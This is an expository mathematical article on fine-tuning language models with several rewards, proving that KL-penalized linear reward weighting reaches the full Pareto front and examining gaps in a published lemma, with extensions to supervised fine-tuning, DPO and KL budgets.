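# Why linear reward weighting reaches the whole Pareto front in KL-regularized fine-tuning

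## Fine-tuning a language model on several rewards at once

A language model takes a prompt and assigns a probability to every possible response. Developers first train it on a large body of text and then fine-tune it, which means training it further so that its responses score well on some measure of quality. Often they care about several measures, which can conflict on some prompts. For example, a chat assistant should be helpful and harmless, and a model for mathematics should be correct and brief. Developers usually add up the scores with fixed weights and train on the total, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Researchers have published conflicting answers to the mathematical question of whether such weighted sums can produce every worthwhile compromise between the aims or only some of them.

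### Policies and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. A policy, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to each prompt. A language model is a policy, and normally a stochastic one, meaning it can give different responses to the same prompt. A deterministic policy always gives the same response to the same prompt. The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before this round of fine-tuning.

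In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method. People look at two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a network that gives each response a score r, assuming that people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability exp(r(1)) / (exp(r(1)) + exp(r(2))). Under this assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, people prefer a response that scores one point higher about 73 percent of the time. Only differences in score matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the policy that fine-tuning aims for.

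A reward can also come from a program that checks the response. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used two such rewards to train a small model to call software tools. One was 0 or 1 for correct formatting, and the other ranged from −3 to 3 for choosing the right tool and parameters. The training objective has the same form wherever the rewards come from, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out.

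With m objectives, each response y receives a reward vector r(y) = (r_1(y), ..., r_m(y)), with one score per objective. For example, *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses helpfulness and harmlessness as its first test case. On a hazardous request, a detailed answer may score high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness, a flat refusal may do the reverse, and a vague answer may land in the middle on both. A policy's performance is its expected reward vector, the mean of r(y) over the responses it produces.

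### The KL penalty

If developers maximize only a single expected reward and one response has the highest score, the best policy gives that response every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. In practice, text becomes less fluent and less varied, and they list reports of this from translation, summarization, dialogue and code generation. Another problem, which Rafailov and colleagues point out, is that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from.

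Both problems call for a measure of how far a policy has moved. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, of π from π_ref is

KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ),

with natural logarithms. For each response that π produces, one asks how many times likelier it is under π than under π_ref, takes the logarithm, and averages. The result is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. A policy that always gives a response to which the reference assigned probability 1/3 has a divergence of log 3, about 1.10. If π gives any probability to a response that the reference never gives, the divergence is infinite.

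The fine-tuning objective is then

E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref),

where E_π[r] is the expected reward and β, a number above zero, sets the strength of the penalty. One can read β as a price, the amount of reward that a unit of divergence has to earn. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. Zhong and colleagues use 0.02 in their reinforcement-learning runs. These figures say little by themselves, because doubling all the rewards and β together leaves the best policy where it was.

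The formulas above leave out the prompt. Training averages the objective over many prompts, but if the policy's probabilities can be set freely for each prompt, each prompt is a separate problem. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) make the same simplification in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, where they work with a finite list of responses. They state that it requires a class of policies expressive enough to contain the best distribution for each prompt. A real network uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so it may not meet this requirement, but assuming that it does is harmless for setting up the mathematics.

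### The best policy for a single reward

The objective has an exact solution, and three lines of algebra produce it. Write Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and let π_r be the policy with π_r(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Then

E_π[r] − β KL(π, π_ref) = β Σ_y π(y) [ r(y)/β − log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

= β Σ_y π(y) log( Z π_r(y) / π(y) )

= β log Z − β KL(π, π_r).

The first line expands the definitions, the second combines the terms under one logarithm, and the third separates out Z, which is the same for every policy. The remaining term is −β KL(π, π_r). A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so π_r is the unique maximizer and attains the value β log Z. Any other policy π falls short of this optimum by exactly β KL(π, π_r).

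Rafailov and colleagues derive the same optimum in an appendix, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) states the identity in the form used here. The result is older than language models. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. The economist Gans (2026) describes RLHF as exponential tilting in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. "Tilted policy" is a good name for π_r, which multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Every response that was possible under the reference remains possible. When β = 0.1, having a reward 0.1 higher than another response's multiplies a response's odds against it by e, about 2.7, and having a reward 1 higher multiplies them by about 22,000.

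Nobody computes π_r for a language model directly, because Z sums over every possible response, so training only approximates it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* adds that popular algorithms such as PPO and GRPO optimize surrogates of the objective.

### Adding the rewards up

For several rewards, Zhong and colleagues define one penalized objective per reward. Collected into a list, these form the penalized value vector J(π), whose entry i is

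J_i(π) = E_π[r_i] − β KL(π, π_ref).

Linear weighting, also called linear scalarization, trains on the single reward w·r = w_1 r_1 + ... + w_m r_m, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. Because the weights sum to one and each penalized value has the same penalty, the weighted sum of these values is E_π[w·r] − β KL(π, π_ref). This is the single-reward problem with reward w·r, so its unique solution is the tilted policy π_w, whose probabilities are proportional to π_ref exp(w·r/β).

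Most developers combine the rewards in a weighted sum. Liu and colleagues call this "common practice", *DVAO* (2026) describes a convex combination of the rewards (nonnegative weights that sum to 1) as the usual choice, and *SMOPD* (2026) describes folding the rewards into one objective as the standard treatment. The KL penalty is less universal. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) treats it as optional in GRPO and analyses training without it, and the formula for π_w does not apply in that case.

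A small example makes the formula concrete. A prompt has three possible responses, a, b and c, with reward vectors

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.4, 0.4).

Here a is the detailed answer, b is the refusal and c is the vague answer. The reference policy gives each response probability 1/3, and β = 0.1.

With equal weights, the weighted rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by β and exponentiating gives multipliers of e⁵ ≈ 148.4 for a and b and e⁴ ≈ 54.6 for c. After rescaling, the probabilities are 0.422, 0.422 and 0.155. The expected reward on each objective is 0.484, and subtracting the penalty of 0.008 leaves a penalized value of 0.476. The formula β log Z gives the same value.

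With weights (1, 0), only the first reward counts. The multipliers are e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 for a, 1 for b and 54.6 for c, and the tilted policy outputs a with probability about 0.997.

| Policy | Probabilities of a, b, c | Expected rewards | Penalty β·KL | Penalized values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.467, 0.467 | 0 | 0.467, 0.467 |
| Tilt for weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.422, 0.422, 0.155 | 0.484, 0.484 | 0.008 | 0.476, 0.476 |
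| Tilt for weights (1, 0) | 0.997, 0.00005, 0.002 | 0.998, 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.890, −0.107 |

The second penalized value in the last row is negative because the policy gets almost no reward on that objective, but the full penalty is still subtracted. We can also use the table to check how much value a suboptimal policy loses. With equal weights, the last policy's value is (0.890 − 0.107)/2, or about 0.392, which is 0.085 below the optimum of 0.476. This gap matches β times the policy's divergence from the equal-weight tilt, which is also 0.085.

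### Pareto optimality and convex sets

Neither of the two tilted policies is better than the other on both objectives. The standard way to compare policies without choosing weights comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*). A policy is Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of objective vectors that the Pareto-optimal policies attain. In the example, the equal-weight tilt scores 0.476 on both objectives and the reference policy scores 0.467 on both, so the tilt dominates the reference and the reference is not Pareto-optimal.

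It matters that the model is allowed to randomize. If it had to give the same response every time, all three choices would be Pareto-optimal, because none dominates another. But no weights would select c, because its weighted reward is always 0.4, while the better of a and b always reaches at least 0.5. If the model can randomize, giving a and b with equal probability yields expected rewards of (0.5, 0.5), which beats always giving c on both rewards.

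The difference comes from convexity. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, so a disc is convex but a crescent is not. Three isolated points do not form a convex set, but the policies over three responses do, because averaging the probabilities of two policies gives another policy. The expected reward vectors of these policies fill the triangle with corners a, b and c. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes linear weighting as sweeping a flat surface across the space of objective vectors, with the weights setting its slant. In two dimensions the surface is a line. It moves outward until it is about to leave the set, and the last points it touches are the solutions for those weights. If the front has a dent, the line last touches the set at the rims of the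 dent, never at the bottom.

Developers rely on weighted sums, but a standard warning in multi-objective reinforcement learning is that these miss solutions on non-convex parts of the Pareto front. Lu and colleagues apply the warning to language models, writing that fixed weights "provably" fail on non-convex fronts and citing two surveys of the field. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the same failure among the limitations of its own method. But Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, state that with a KL penalty every Pareto-optimal policy is the solution for some choice of weights, and Zhong and colleagues reach the same conclusion for a sufficiently expressive model. As general statements about KL-penalized fine-tuning with fixed weights, the two claims contradict each other. The argument for the second is that expected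 reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex in them, so each penalized value is concave, meaning that a blend of two policies is worth at least the same blend of their values. Under that condition, weighted sums can reach every Pareto-optimal policy.

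## The argument from concavity, step by step

The argument is for one prompt with finitely many possible responses, which any limit on response length guarantees. We can ignore responses that the reference policy never gives, because any policy that used one would incur an infinite penalty. The claim is that the Pareto-optimal policies for the penalized values J_1, ..., J_m are exactly the tilted policies π_w, where the weights w are non-negative and sum to one.

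### Mixing two policies

Suppose we have two policies, π and π′, and a number α between 0 and 1. We toss a coin that lands heads with probability α, then draw the response from π on heads and from π′ on tails. The responses follow the distribution μ = απ + (1 − α)π′, which is also a policy.

Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the expected reward of μ is exactly the blend of the other two:

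E_μ[r_i] = α E_π[r_i] + (1 − α) E_π′[r_i].

The KL divergence behaves differently. Write KL(μ, π_ref) as a sum over responses, split each μ(y) into its two parts, and subtract the result from the blend of the two original divergences. The reference policy cancels, which leaves

α KL(π, π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π′, π_ref) − KL(μ, π_ref) = α KL(π, μ) + (1 − α) KL(π′, μ).

Call the right-hand side S. It is a sum of divergences, so it is never negative, and when α is strictly between 0 and 1 it is zero only if π and π′ are the same policy. Putting the reward and the penalty together gives, for every objective i,

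J_i(μ) = α J_i(π) + (1 − α) J_i(π′) + βS.

This gives the concavity that the argument needs. Mixing two different policies raises every penalized objective above the weighted average of their values by exactly βS, because every objective includes the same penalty.

In the earlier example with three responses and β = 0.1, the tilt for weights (1, 0) had penalized values (0.890, −0.107), and by symmetry the tilt for weights (0, 1) has (−0.107, 0.890). These vectors average 0.392 on each objective. Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin produces responses a and b with probability 0.499 each, and this mixture scores 0.461 on each objective. The gain of 0.069 over the average equals βS, where S is 0.691 here. But the tilt for equal weights scores 0.476 on each objective, so the mixture is not Pareto-optimal, even though both of the policies it combines are.

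### From a Pareto-optimal policy to its weights

The next step is to show that D, the downward closure of the achievable set, is convex. The achievable set contains the vectors J(π) of all policies, and D adds every vector that is no better than one of these on any objective. Suppose v and v′ are in D, with v no better than J(π) and v′ no better than J(π′). Then the blend αv + (1 − α)v′ is no better than αJ(π) + (1 − α)J(π′), which is no better than J(μ). So the blend is also in D, and D is convex.

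Now let π* be a Pareto-optimal policy. No vector in D beats J(π*) on every objective at once, since some policy would then beat it too. The vectors that do beat J(π*) on every objective form another convex set, and it does not overlap with D. Two convex sets that do not overlap always have a flat surface between them. This surface passes through J(π*), and its slant gives numbers w_1, ..., w_m, not all zero, such that

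w·v ≤ w·J(π*) for every v in D.

None of these numbers can be negative. If w_1 were negative, lowering the first entry of J(π*) would raise the weighted sum above w·J(π*). The new vector would still be in D, because lowering an entry never takes a vector out of D, so this would contradict the inequality. We can therefore divide the numbers by their total to get weights that sum to one.

The inequality holds for every achievable vector, so π* maximizes w·J(π) over all policies. Maximizing w·J(π) is the single-reward problem with reward w·r, and its only solution is π_w, so π* = π_w.

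The formula for π_w also lets us test whether a policy is Pareto optimal without searching through policies. Taking logarithms shows that a policy π is a tilt for weights w exactly when β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) equals w·r(y) plus a constant that is the same for all responses. In the example, the half-and-half mixture gives a and b equal probability, so the weights would have to be equal. With equal weights, c would be e times less likely than a, but in the mixture it is about 200 times less likely, so the mixture fails the test.

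### No choice of weights leads to a dominated policy

For the converse, start with any weights w, including weights with some zeros. The single-reward calculation showed that every policy π falls short of the optimum by a known amount:

w·J(π_w) − w·J(π) = β KL(π, π_w).

If π differs from π_w, the right-hand side is positive. If π dominated π_w, it would be at least as good on every objective, and the left-hand side could not be positive. So no policy dominates π_w. The left-hand side is also a weighted average of the amounts by which π falls short of π_w on each objective, so on at least one objective π falls short by at least β KL(π, π_w).

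The same proof works for many prompts after averaging over them. We mix the two policies separately for each prompt, and the flat surface gives a single weight vector for all prompts. A reward model's arbitrary zero point does not matter, because adding a constant to one reward shifts the achievable set without changing which policies dominate which.

The equivalence has precedents in optimization. De Bernardi, Miglierina and colleagues (2023) note in *Stochastic Approximation in Convex Multiobjective Optimization* that when all the functions to be minimized are strictly convex, a point is Pareto-optimal if and only if it minimizes some weighted sum of them with non-negative weights. They state this for functions on a whole vector space. Policies occupy only part of such a space, but the proof requires only that mixtures of policies are also policies. Jiang and colleagues derive their version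 from stronger assumptions, including twice-differentiable objectives, whereas the argument above uses no derivatives. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) studied multi-step decision problems and added the same strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward. They proved that each weight vector then gives one Pareto-optimal value vector, that this vector changes continuously with the weights, and that every Pareto-optimal value vector can be obtained this way.

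### Weak Pareto optimality and zero weights

Textbook versions of the result often include a qualification about zero weights, which uses a looser notion of optimality. A policy is weakly Pareto-optimal if no allowed policy is strictly better on every objective. Every Pareto-optimal policy is weakly Pareto-optimal, but a weakly Pareto-optimal policy may not be Pareto-optimal. Qiu and colleagues give an example with five actions, two of which have rewards (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7). No action beats 0.8 on the first reward, so both are weakly Pareto-optimal. The second is also Pareto-optimal, but the first is not, because the second matches it on the first reward and beats it on the other.

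With weights (1, 0), both actions score 0.8. More generally, when some weights are zero, a maximizer of the weighted sum may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. When all weights are positive, every maximizer is Pareto-optimal, because improving one objective without worsening another would raise the sum. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) describes both facts as well known.

But requiring all weights to be positive can miss some Pareto-optimal points. On a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin, with both coordinates to be maximized, the point (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal because no other point has a first coordinate as high as 1. Yet any positive weight on the second coordinate moves the best point up along the rim, so only the weights (1, 0) select this point. Polytopes, which are convex sets with flat faces, do not have this problem. Qiu and colleagues prove that without a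 penalty the value vectors of stochastic policies form a polytope, and that positive weights then find exactly the Pareto-optimal policies.

The KL penalty makes the front curved, like the edge of the disc, so reaching all of it requires zero weights. In the three-response example, a tilted policy makes a more likely than b by a factor of exp((w_1 − w_2)/β). This factor is e¹⁰ only for weights (1, 0), so positive weights can get arbitrarily close to that tilt but never reach it. Allowing zero weights doesn't let in dominated policies, because the penalty gives each weighted sum a single maximizer, and a dominated policy could maximize the sum only by tying with a policy that dominates it. De Bernardi and colleagues make the same point for strictly convex functions in general, for which weak and full Pareto optimality coincide.

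In Qiu and colleagues' example, the tilt for weights (1, 0) is Pareto-optimal once a KL penalty is added, even though with a uniform reference it gives the actions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.7) equal probability. Moving probability from the first action to the second would raise the expected second reward and leave the expected first reward unchanged. But it would also increase the divergence from the reference, and both penalized values include the KL penalty. The first penalized value would therefore fall, so the new policy would not dominate the old one.

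### Which set is convex

Linear weighting can recover the full Pareto front even when the front is not a convex set. In the disc example, weights reach every point on the front, which is a quarter of a circle. This arc is not convex, because the straight segment between its ends does not stay on it. Papers often state the condition for linear weighting loosely. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), for example, repeats the usual statement that linear weighting can recover the full front when the front is convex, which is too strict if taken literally.

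A more careful version asks for the achievable set to be convex. That is sufficient, but the penalized value vectors do not generally meet the condition. The simplest counterexample has two responses, a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), with a uniform reference and β = 0.1. A policy is then a single number p, the probability of a, and as p runs from 0 to 1 the penalized value vector traces out a curve:

J(p) = (p − β KL(p), 1 − p − β KL(p)), where KL(p) = log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p).

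| Probability of a | Penalized values |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.069, 0.931 |
| 0.5 | 0.500, 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.931, −0.069 |

The point halfway between the two ends of the curve is (0.431, 0.431). No policy has these values, because the two penalized values differ by 2p − 1 and are equal only at p = 0.5, where both are 0.5. So the achievable set is not convex. The point belongs to the downward closure, which is the curve plus everything below and to the left of it, because (0.5, 0.5) is better on both objectives. This larger region is convex, and the curve forms its upper right edge, which bulges outwards.

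Nearly all of this curve is Pareto-optimal. The tilts for weights from (0, 1) to (1, 0) cover all values of p from about 0.00005 to 0.99995. Outside this range, moving p back towards the middle improves both objectives, because the penalty falls faster than the expected reward does.

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* mentions directional convexity, a condition slightly weaker than convexity that also lets weighted sums reach every Pareto-optimal point. Roughly, a blend of two achievable vectors may lie outside the achievable set, but it must be possible to bring it back in by moving it in a fixed direction. KL-penalized fine-tuning has this property because, by the formula for J_i(μ), adding βS to every entry of a blend of two value vectors always gives an achievable vector.

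### The gap in Panacea's proof

The distinction between the achievable set and its downward closure matters for a theorem about Panacea, Zhong and colleagues' method for training one language model that takes the weights as an extra input. They state in Theorem 4.1 that this model recovers the whole Pareto front if it can reach the maximum of the combined objective for any weights and if the available policies include every probability distribution over responses. The theorem covers linear weighting and a worst-case way of combining objectives. Zhong and colleagues apply it to RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model.

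Their proof for linear weighting relies on Lemma C.3, which states that for any two policies π and π′ and any α, some policy has the value vector αJ(π) + (1 − α)J(π′). This would make the achievable set convex, but the two-response curve shows that the set is not convex for RLHF. For the policies that always give a and always give b, the lemma implies that some policy has the value vector (0.431, 0.431), but no such policy exists.

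The error comes from a step that was valid in its original setting. Zhong and colleagues adapt the lemma from *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, which considers networks that make numerical predictions. There, a random draw selects one of two networks, and the squared error depends only on the selected network's prediction, so averaging over the draw gives exactly the average of the two networks' losses. Zhong and colleagues select between two policies in the same way and average the whole objective over the draw. This is correct for the expected reward. But the KL penalty depends on μ(y), the probability of response y under the final policy, regardless of whether the draw selects π or π′. Averaging over the draw gives a penalty of α KL(π, π_ref) + (1 − α) KL(π′, π_ref), while the penalty in the RLHF objective is KL(μ, π_ref), which is smaller by S.

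The lemma's equation should therefore be an inequality:

J(μ) ≥ αJ(π) + (1 − α)J(π′) on every objective.

The inequality is enough to make the downward closure convex, so the argument with the flat surface applies and linear weighting still reaches the whole front. One could instead restore the equation by using the larger penalty, which would add the missing blends to the achievable set. Every added vector would lie on or below one that an ordinary policy attains, so the front would not change.

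The proof has a second gap. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the weighted optima and the Pareto front are the same set, which also requires every weighted optimum to be Pareto-optimal. They write that this "has been established" but give no proof. The claim is false for convex sets in general because, with the zero weights they allow, ties can produce optima that are only weakly Pareto-optimal. It is true for RLHF because each weighted sum has a single maximizer.

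The theorem in Panacea guarantees the right policy only for "almost every" choice of weights. This is because Panacea maximizes an average over randomly drawn weights, and a wrong policy at a few isolated weight vectors would not change that average.

### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example responses and train the model to make them likely. With one dataset per objective, J_i(π) is the average of log π(y) over the responses in dataset i. J_i does not include a reference policy or β.

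The logarithm is concave, so the log-probability of a response under a mixture of two policies is at least the weighted average of its log-probabilities under each. Lemma C.3 again has an equation where it should have an inequality, but the inequality is again in the direction the argument needs. Suppose that dataset 1 contains response a 90% of the time and response b 10% of the time, and that dataset 2 has the opposite proportions. A policy that matches dataset 1 scores −0.325 on the first objective and −2.083 on the second, and a policy that matches dataset 2 scores the reverse. The average of their scores is −1.204 on each objective, but an equal mixture of the two policies scores higher, at −0.693 on each.

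The weighted optimum also has a simple form. Let p_i be the distribution of responses in dataset i, and let q_w = w_1 p_1 + ... + w_m p_m. The weighted objective is then

Σ_y q_w(y) log π(y) = Σ_y q_w(y) log q_w(y) − KL(q_w, π).

The first term on the right does not depend on π, so the unique maximizer is π = q_w. The Pareto-optimal policies are therefore exactly the weighted mixtures of the data distributions. If a prompt's frequency differs across datasets, each dataset's weight in the mixture for that prompt is its original weight times the prompt's frequency in that dataset, rescaled so the weights sum to one.

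This family differs from the tilted policies of RLHF because mixing data distributions averages probabilities, while tilting with weighted rewards averages log-probabilities, up to a constant. Both sets of objectives are concave, but they define different fronts.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO trains a policy on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by solving the formula for the tilted policy for the reward and substituting the result into the Bradley–Terry model. Write h(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the log-ratio of a response, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The objective for dataset i is the average of

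log σ( β h(preferred response) − β h(rejected response) )

over the comparisons in that dataset. This function is not concave in the policy's probabilities, so mixing policies can make it worse. Take two responses, a uniform reference, β = 0.1, and data that always prefer a to b. A policy that gives a with probability 0.9 scores −0.589, and one that gives a with probability 0.999 scores −0.406, for an average of −0.498. Their equal mixture gives a with probability 0.9495 and scores −0.557, which is below the average. For DPO, the error in Lemma C.3 therefore goes in the wrong direction, and replacing the equation with an inequality does not help.

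Blending log-ratios instead of probabilities repairs the proof. The objective depends on h only through differences between responses, and log σ is concave, so the objective is concave in h. If two policies π and π′ assign positive probability to every response, we can average their log-ratios with weights α and 1 − α and rescale to get a proper policy. Rescaling adds the same constant to every log-ratio, so the differences do not change. The new policy has probabilities proportional to π(y)^α π′(y)^(1−α), and on every DPO objective it scores at least the weighted average of the two original scores. In the numerical example, the new policy gives response a with probability 0.990 and scores −0.491, slightly above the average of −0.498.

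The downward closure of the DPO value vectors is therefore convex, and the flat surface gives weights as before, so every Pareto-optimal policy that assigns positive probability to every response maximizes some weighted sum of the DPO objectives. The converse requires more care than for RLHF.

A maximum may not exist. If dataset 1 always prefers a to b, its objective keeps rising towards zero as the probability of a approaches one. A language model gives every response a positive probability, so it never reaches this limit. If all the weight is on dataset 1, no policy satisfies Panacea's first assumption. If dataset 2 always prefers b to a, an optimum exists whenever both weights are positive, and there σ(β h(a) − β h(b)) equals w_1. A maximum also exists whenever the datasets with positive weight contain both outcomes for every pair they compare.

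The maximizer may also not be unique. Suppose dataset 1 compares only a with b, while dataset 2 also involves c. With weights (1, 0), training determines the odds of a against b but not the probability of c, so some maximizers can be dominated. This cannot happen if the comparisons in the datasets with positive weight link all the responses, directly or through a chain.

Even when these problems do not arise, weighting DPO losses differs from weighting rewards. Zhong and colleagues add up the rewards in their RLHF version and the losses in their DPO version. Suppose people prefer a to b in 99 percent of the comparisons for objective 1 and in 20 percent of those for objective 2, and the weights are one third and two thirds. Weighting the DPO losses pools the votes, which gives a weighted share of 46 percent for a, so the trained policy favours b. Fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model to each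 objective and weighting the rewards averages the log-odds instead. The log-odds are 4.60 and −1.39, and their weighted average is 0.61, so the trained policy favours a. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the odds are about 4 to 1 for b when the losses are weighted and about 435 to 1 for a when the rewards are weighted.

With only two responses, the two methods produce the same range of policies but at different weights, while with three or more they can produce different policies. Suppose that people compare every pair in the three-response example equally often, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with that example's rewards. Equal weights on the DPO losses then produce a policy that gives a and b equal probability and c probability 0.163. The only tilted policy that gives a and b equal probability is the equal-weight one, which gives c probability 0.155, so no tilted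 policy matches the DPO policy. The DPO policy is Pareto-optimal for the DPO objectives but not for the penalized values, although here it is only about 0.00002 below the equal-weight tilt on each penalized value.

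## Which Pareto front the weights reach

The equivalence between weights and Pareto-optimal policies holds for the penalized values J_1, ..., J_m at one fixed β. Papers on fine-tuning with several rewards also draw Pareto fronts for other quantities, often the expected rewards alone. Tilted policies reach or approach all these fronts, but each front requires its own combination of weights and penalty strengths.

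| Front | What the policies trade off | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-penalty front | Penalized values at one β | All weights that sum to one, at that β |
| Budget front | Expected rewards, among policies with KL divergence at most K | All weights that sum to one, with β retuned for each |
| Reward–KL front | Expected rewards and KL divergence, as m + 1 separate objectives | All weights at all values of β |
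| No-penalty front | Expected rewards, among all policies | Weights in the limit as β goes to zero, with ties |

### The log-partition function

The tilted policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(w·r/β), so it depends on the weights and β only through the vector λ = w/β. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) makes the same reduction for a single reward. The entries of λ are non-negative and sum to 1/β. Write π_λ for the policy with probabilities proportional to π_ref exp(λ·r), and define

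A(λ) = log E_ref[exp(λ·r)],

where E_ref averages over the responses of the reference policy. Statisticians call A the log-partition function. It is the logarithm of the sum Z from the single-reward problem, so the best value of the weighted objective, β log Z, equals β A(w/β).

Differentiating A with respect to λ_i brings down a factor of r_i:

∂A/∂λ_i = E_ref[r_i exp(λ·r)] / E_ref[exp(λ·r)] = E_{π_λ}[r_i].

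The gradient of A is therefore the expected reward vector under the tilted policy, and its Hessian is the covariance matrix of the rewards under the same policy. Both results are standard. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states them for exponential families in general, and *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives them for tilting by several scores at once.

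The divergence also follows from A. The logarithm of π_λ(y)/π_ref(y) is λ·r(y) − A(λ), and averaging it over the responses of π_λ gives

KL(π_λ, π_ref) = λ·∇A(λ) − A(λ).

In the three-response example with equal weights and β = 0.1, λ is (5, 5), both expected rewards are 0.484, and A is 4.763. The divergence is 4.845 − 4.763, or about 0.081, and multiplying by β gives the penalty of 0.008 from the earlier table.

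We can also start from a target vector v of expected rewards and ask how little divergence is enough to attain it. The identity behind the single-reward solution, divided by β, shows that every policy π with expected rewards v satisfies

KL(π, π_ref) = λ·v − A(λ) + KL(π, π_λ)

for every λ. The last term is never negative, so the divergence is at least λ·v − A(λ). If some π_λ has expected rewards exactly v, it attains this bound. The least divergence is then

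A*(v) = max over λ of [ λ·v − A(λ) ],

which is the convex conjugate of A. Lasserre (2026), in *Connecting max-entropy with computational geometry, LP and SDP*, gives this relation for general distributions, with the typical condition that v lies in the relative interior of the set of attainable averages, which leaves out its edges. *Gradient-free optimization via integration* (2024) quotes a theorem of Wainwright and Jordan that the gradient of A reaches every interior vector, provided the scores are not redundant.

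The maximum runs over all vectors λ, including those with negative entries. λ_i is the derivative of A*(v) with respect to v_i, so it is the rate at which the required divergence grows with reward i. If λ_i is negative, a policy could get more of reward i with less divergence and no loss on the other rewards. The λ for a Pareto-optimal policy therefore has no negative entries.

### KL divergence as another objective

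On the reward–KL front, higher expected reward and lower divergence both count as improvements. For any non-negative λ, π_λ is the only policy that maximizes λ·E_π[r] − KL(π, π_ref), so no policy dominates it.

Conversely, a Pareto-optimal policy has the least divergence among all policies whose expected rewards are at least as high. If it gives every response positive probability, it equals π_λ for some non-negative λ, by the flat-surface argument. The remaining Pareto-optimal policies give some responses zero probability. One of them is the policy that always gives response a in the three-response example, and tilts approach it as λ_1 grows without limit.

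Fixing β restricts λ to vectors whose entries sum to 1/β. With two rewards, the fixed-penalty front corresponds to a line segment in the plane of λ, while the reward–KL front corresponds to the whole quadrant of non-negative vectors. The corner λ = (0, 0) gives the reference policy, which is on the reward–KL front because no other policy has zero divergence, even though the equal-weight tilt had higher penalized values for both rewards at β = 0.1.

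### A budget for the divergence

Developers can limit divergence to at most K and maximize the reward among policies within that limit, instead of penalizing divergence. Gölz and colleagues state that the two formulations are equivalent for RLHF if the penalty strength may also be zero or infinite, and they call this equivalence standard.

Suppose π maximizes the penalized reward and has divergence K. Any policy with divergence at most K has a penalty no larger than π's. If it also had a higher expected reward, its penalized reward would exceed π's, which is impossible. So π also maximizes expected reward within the divergence budget K.

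For the other direction, the weights are fixed and s = 1/β grows from zero. The divergence of the tilted policy starts at zero and changes at the rate s·Var(w·r), with the variance taken over that policy's responses. Gaikwad gives this formula for a single score. The rate is positive unless all responses have the same weighted reward, so exactly one β gives a divergence of K if K is below a ceiling. The ceiling is −log of the total reference probability of the responses with the highest weighted reward. In the three-response example, it is log 3 ≈ 1.10 for weights (1, 0), where only a is best, and log 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for equal weights, where a and b tie.

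The policies within a KL budget form a convex set, and expected rewards are linear in the policy. Every policy on the Pareto front for that budget therefore maximizes some weighted sum of the rewards. When the budget binds, the maximizer is unique. If two policies tied for the maximum, a mixture of them would have the same weighted reward and strictly less divergence, so another policy within the budget would have a higher weighted reward.

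However, β must change with the weights to keep the KL budget fixed. The equal-weight tilt at β = 0.1 uses a budget of 0.081. With weights (1, 0), the same budget requires a β of about 1.02, ten times as high, and gives expected rewards of (0.633, 0.309). Keeping β at 0.1 would give a divergence of 1.08. The equal-weight reward hardly varies between responses (0.5, 0.5 and 0.4), so the policy barely moves unless the penalty is weak.

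In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) derive the tilt for a single reward and a budget on each prompt. They also show that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is ε below the optimum, its divergence from the optimal tilt is at most ε/β, where β is the penalty strength that matches the budget.

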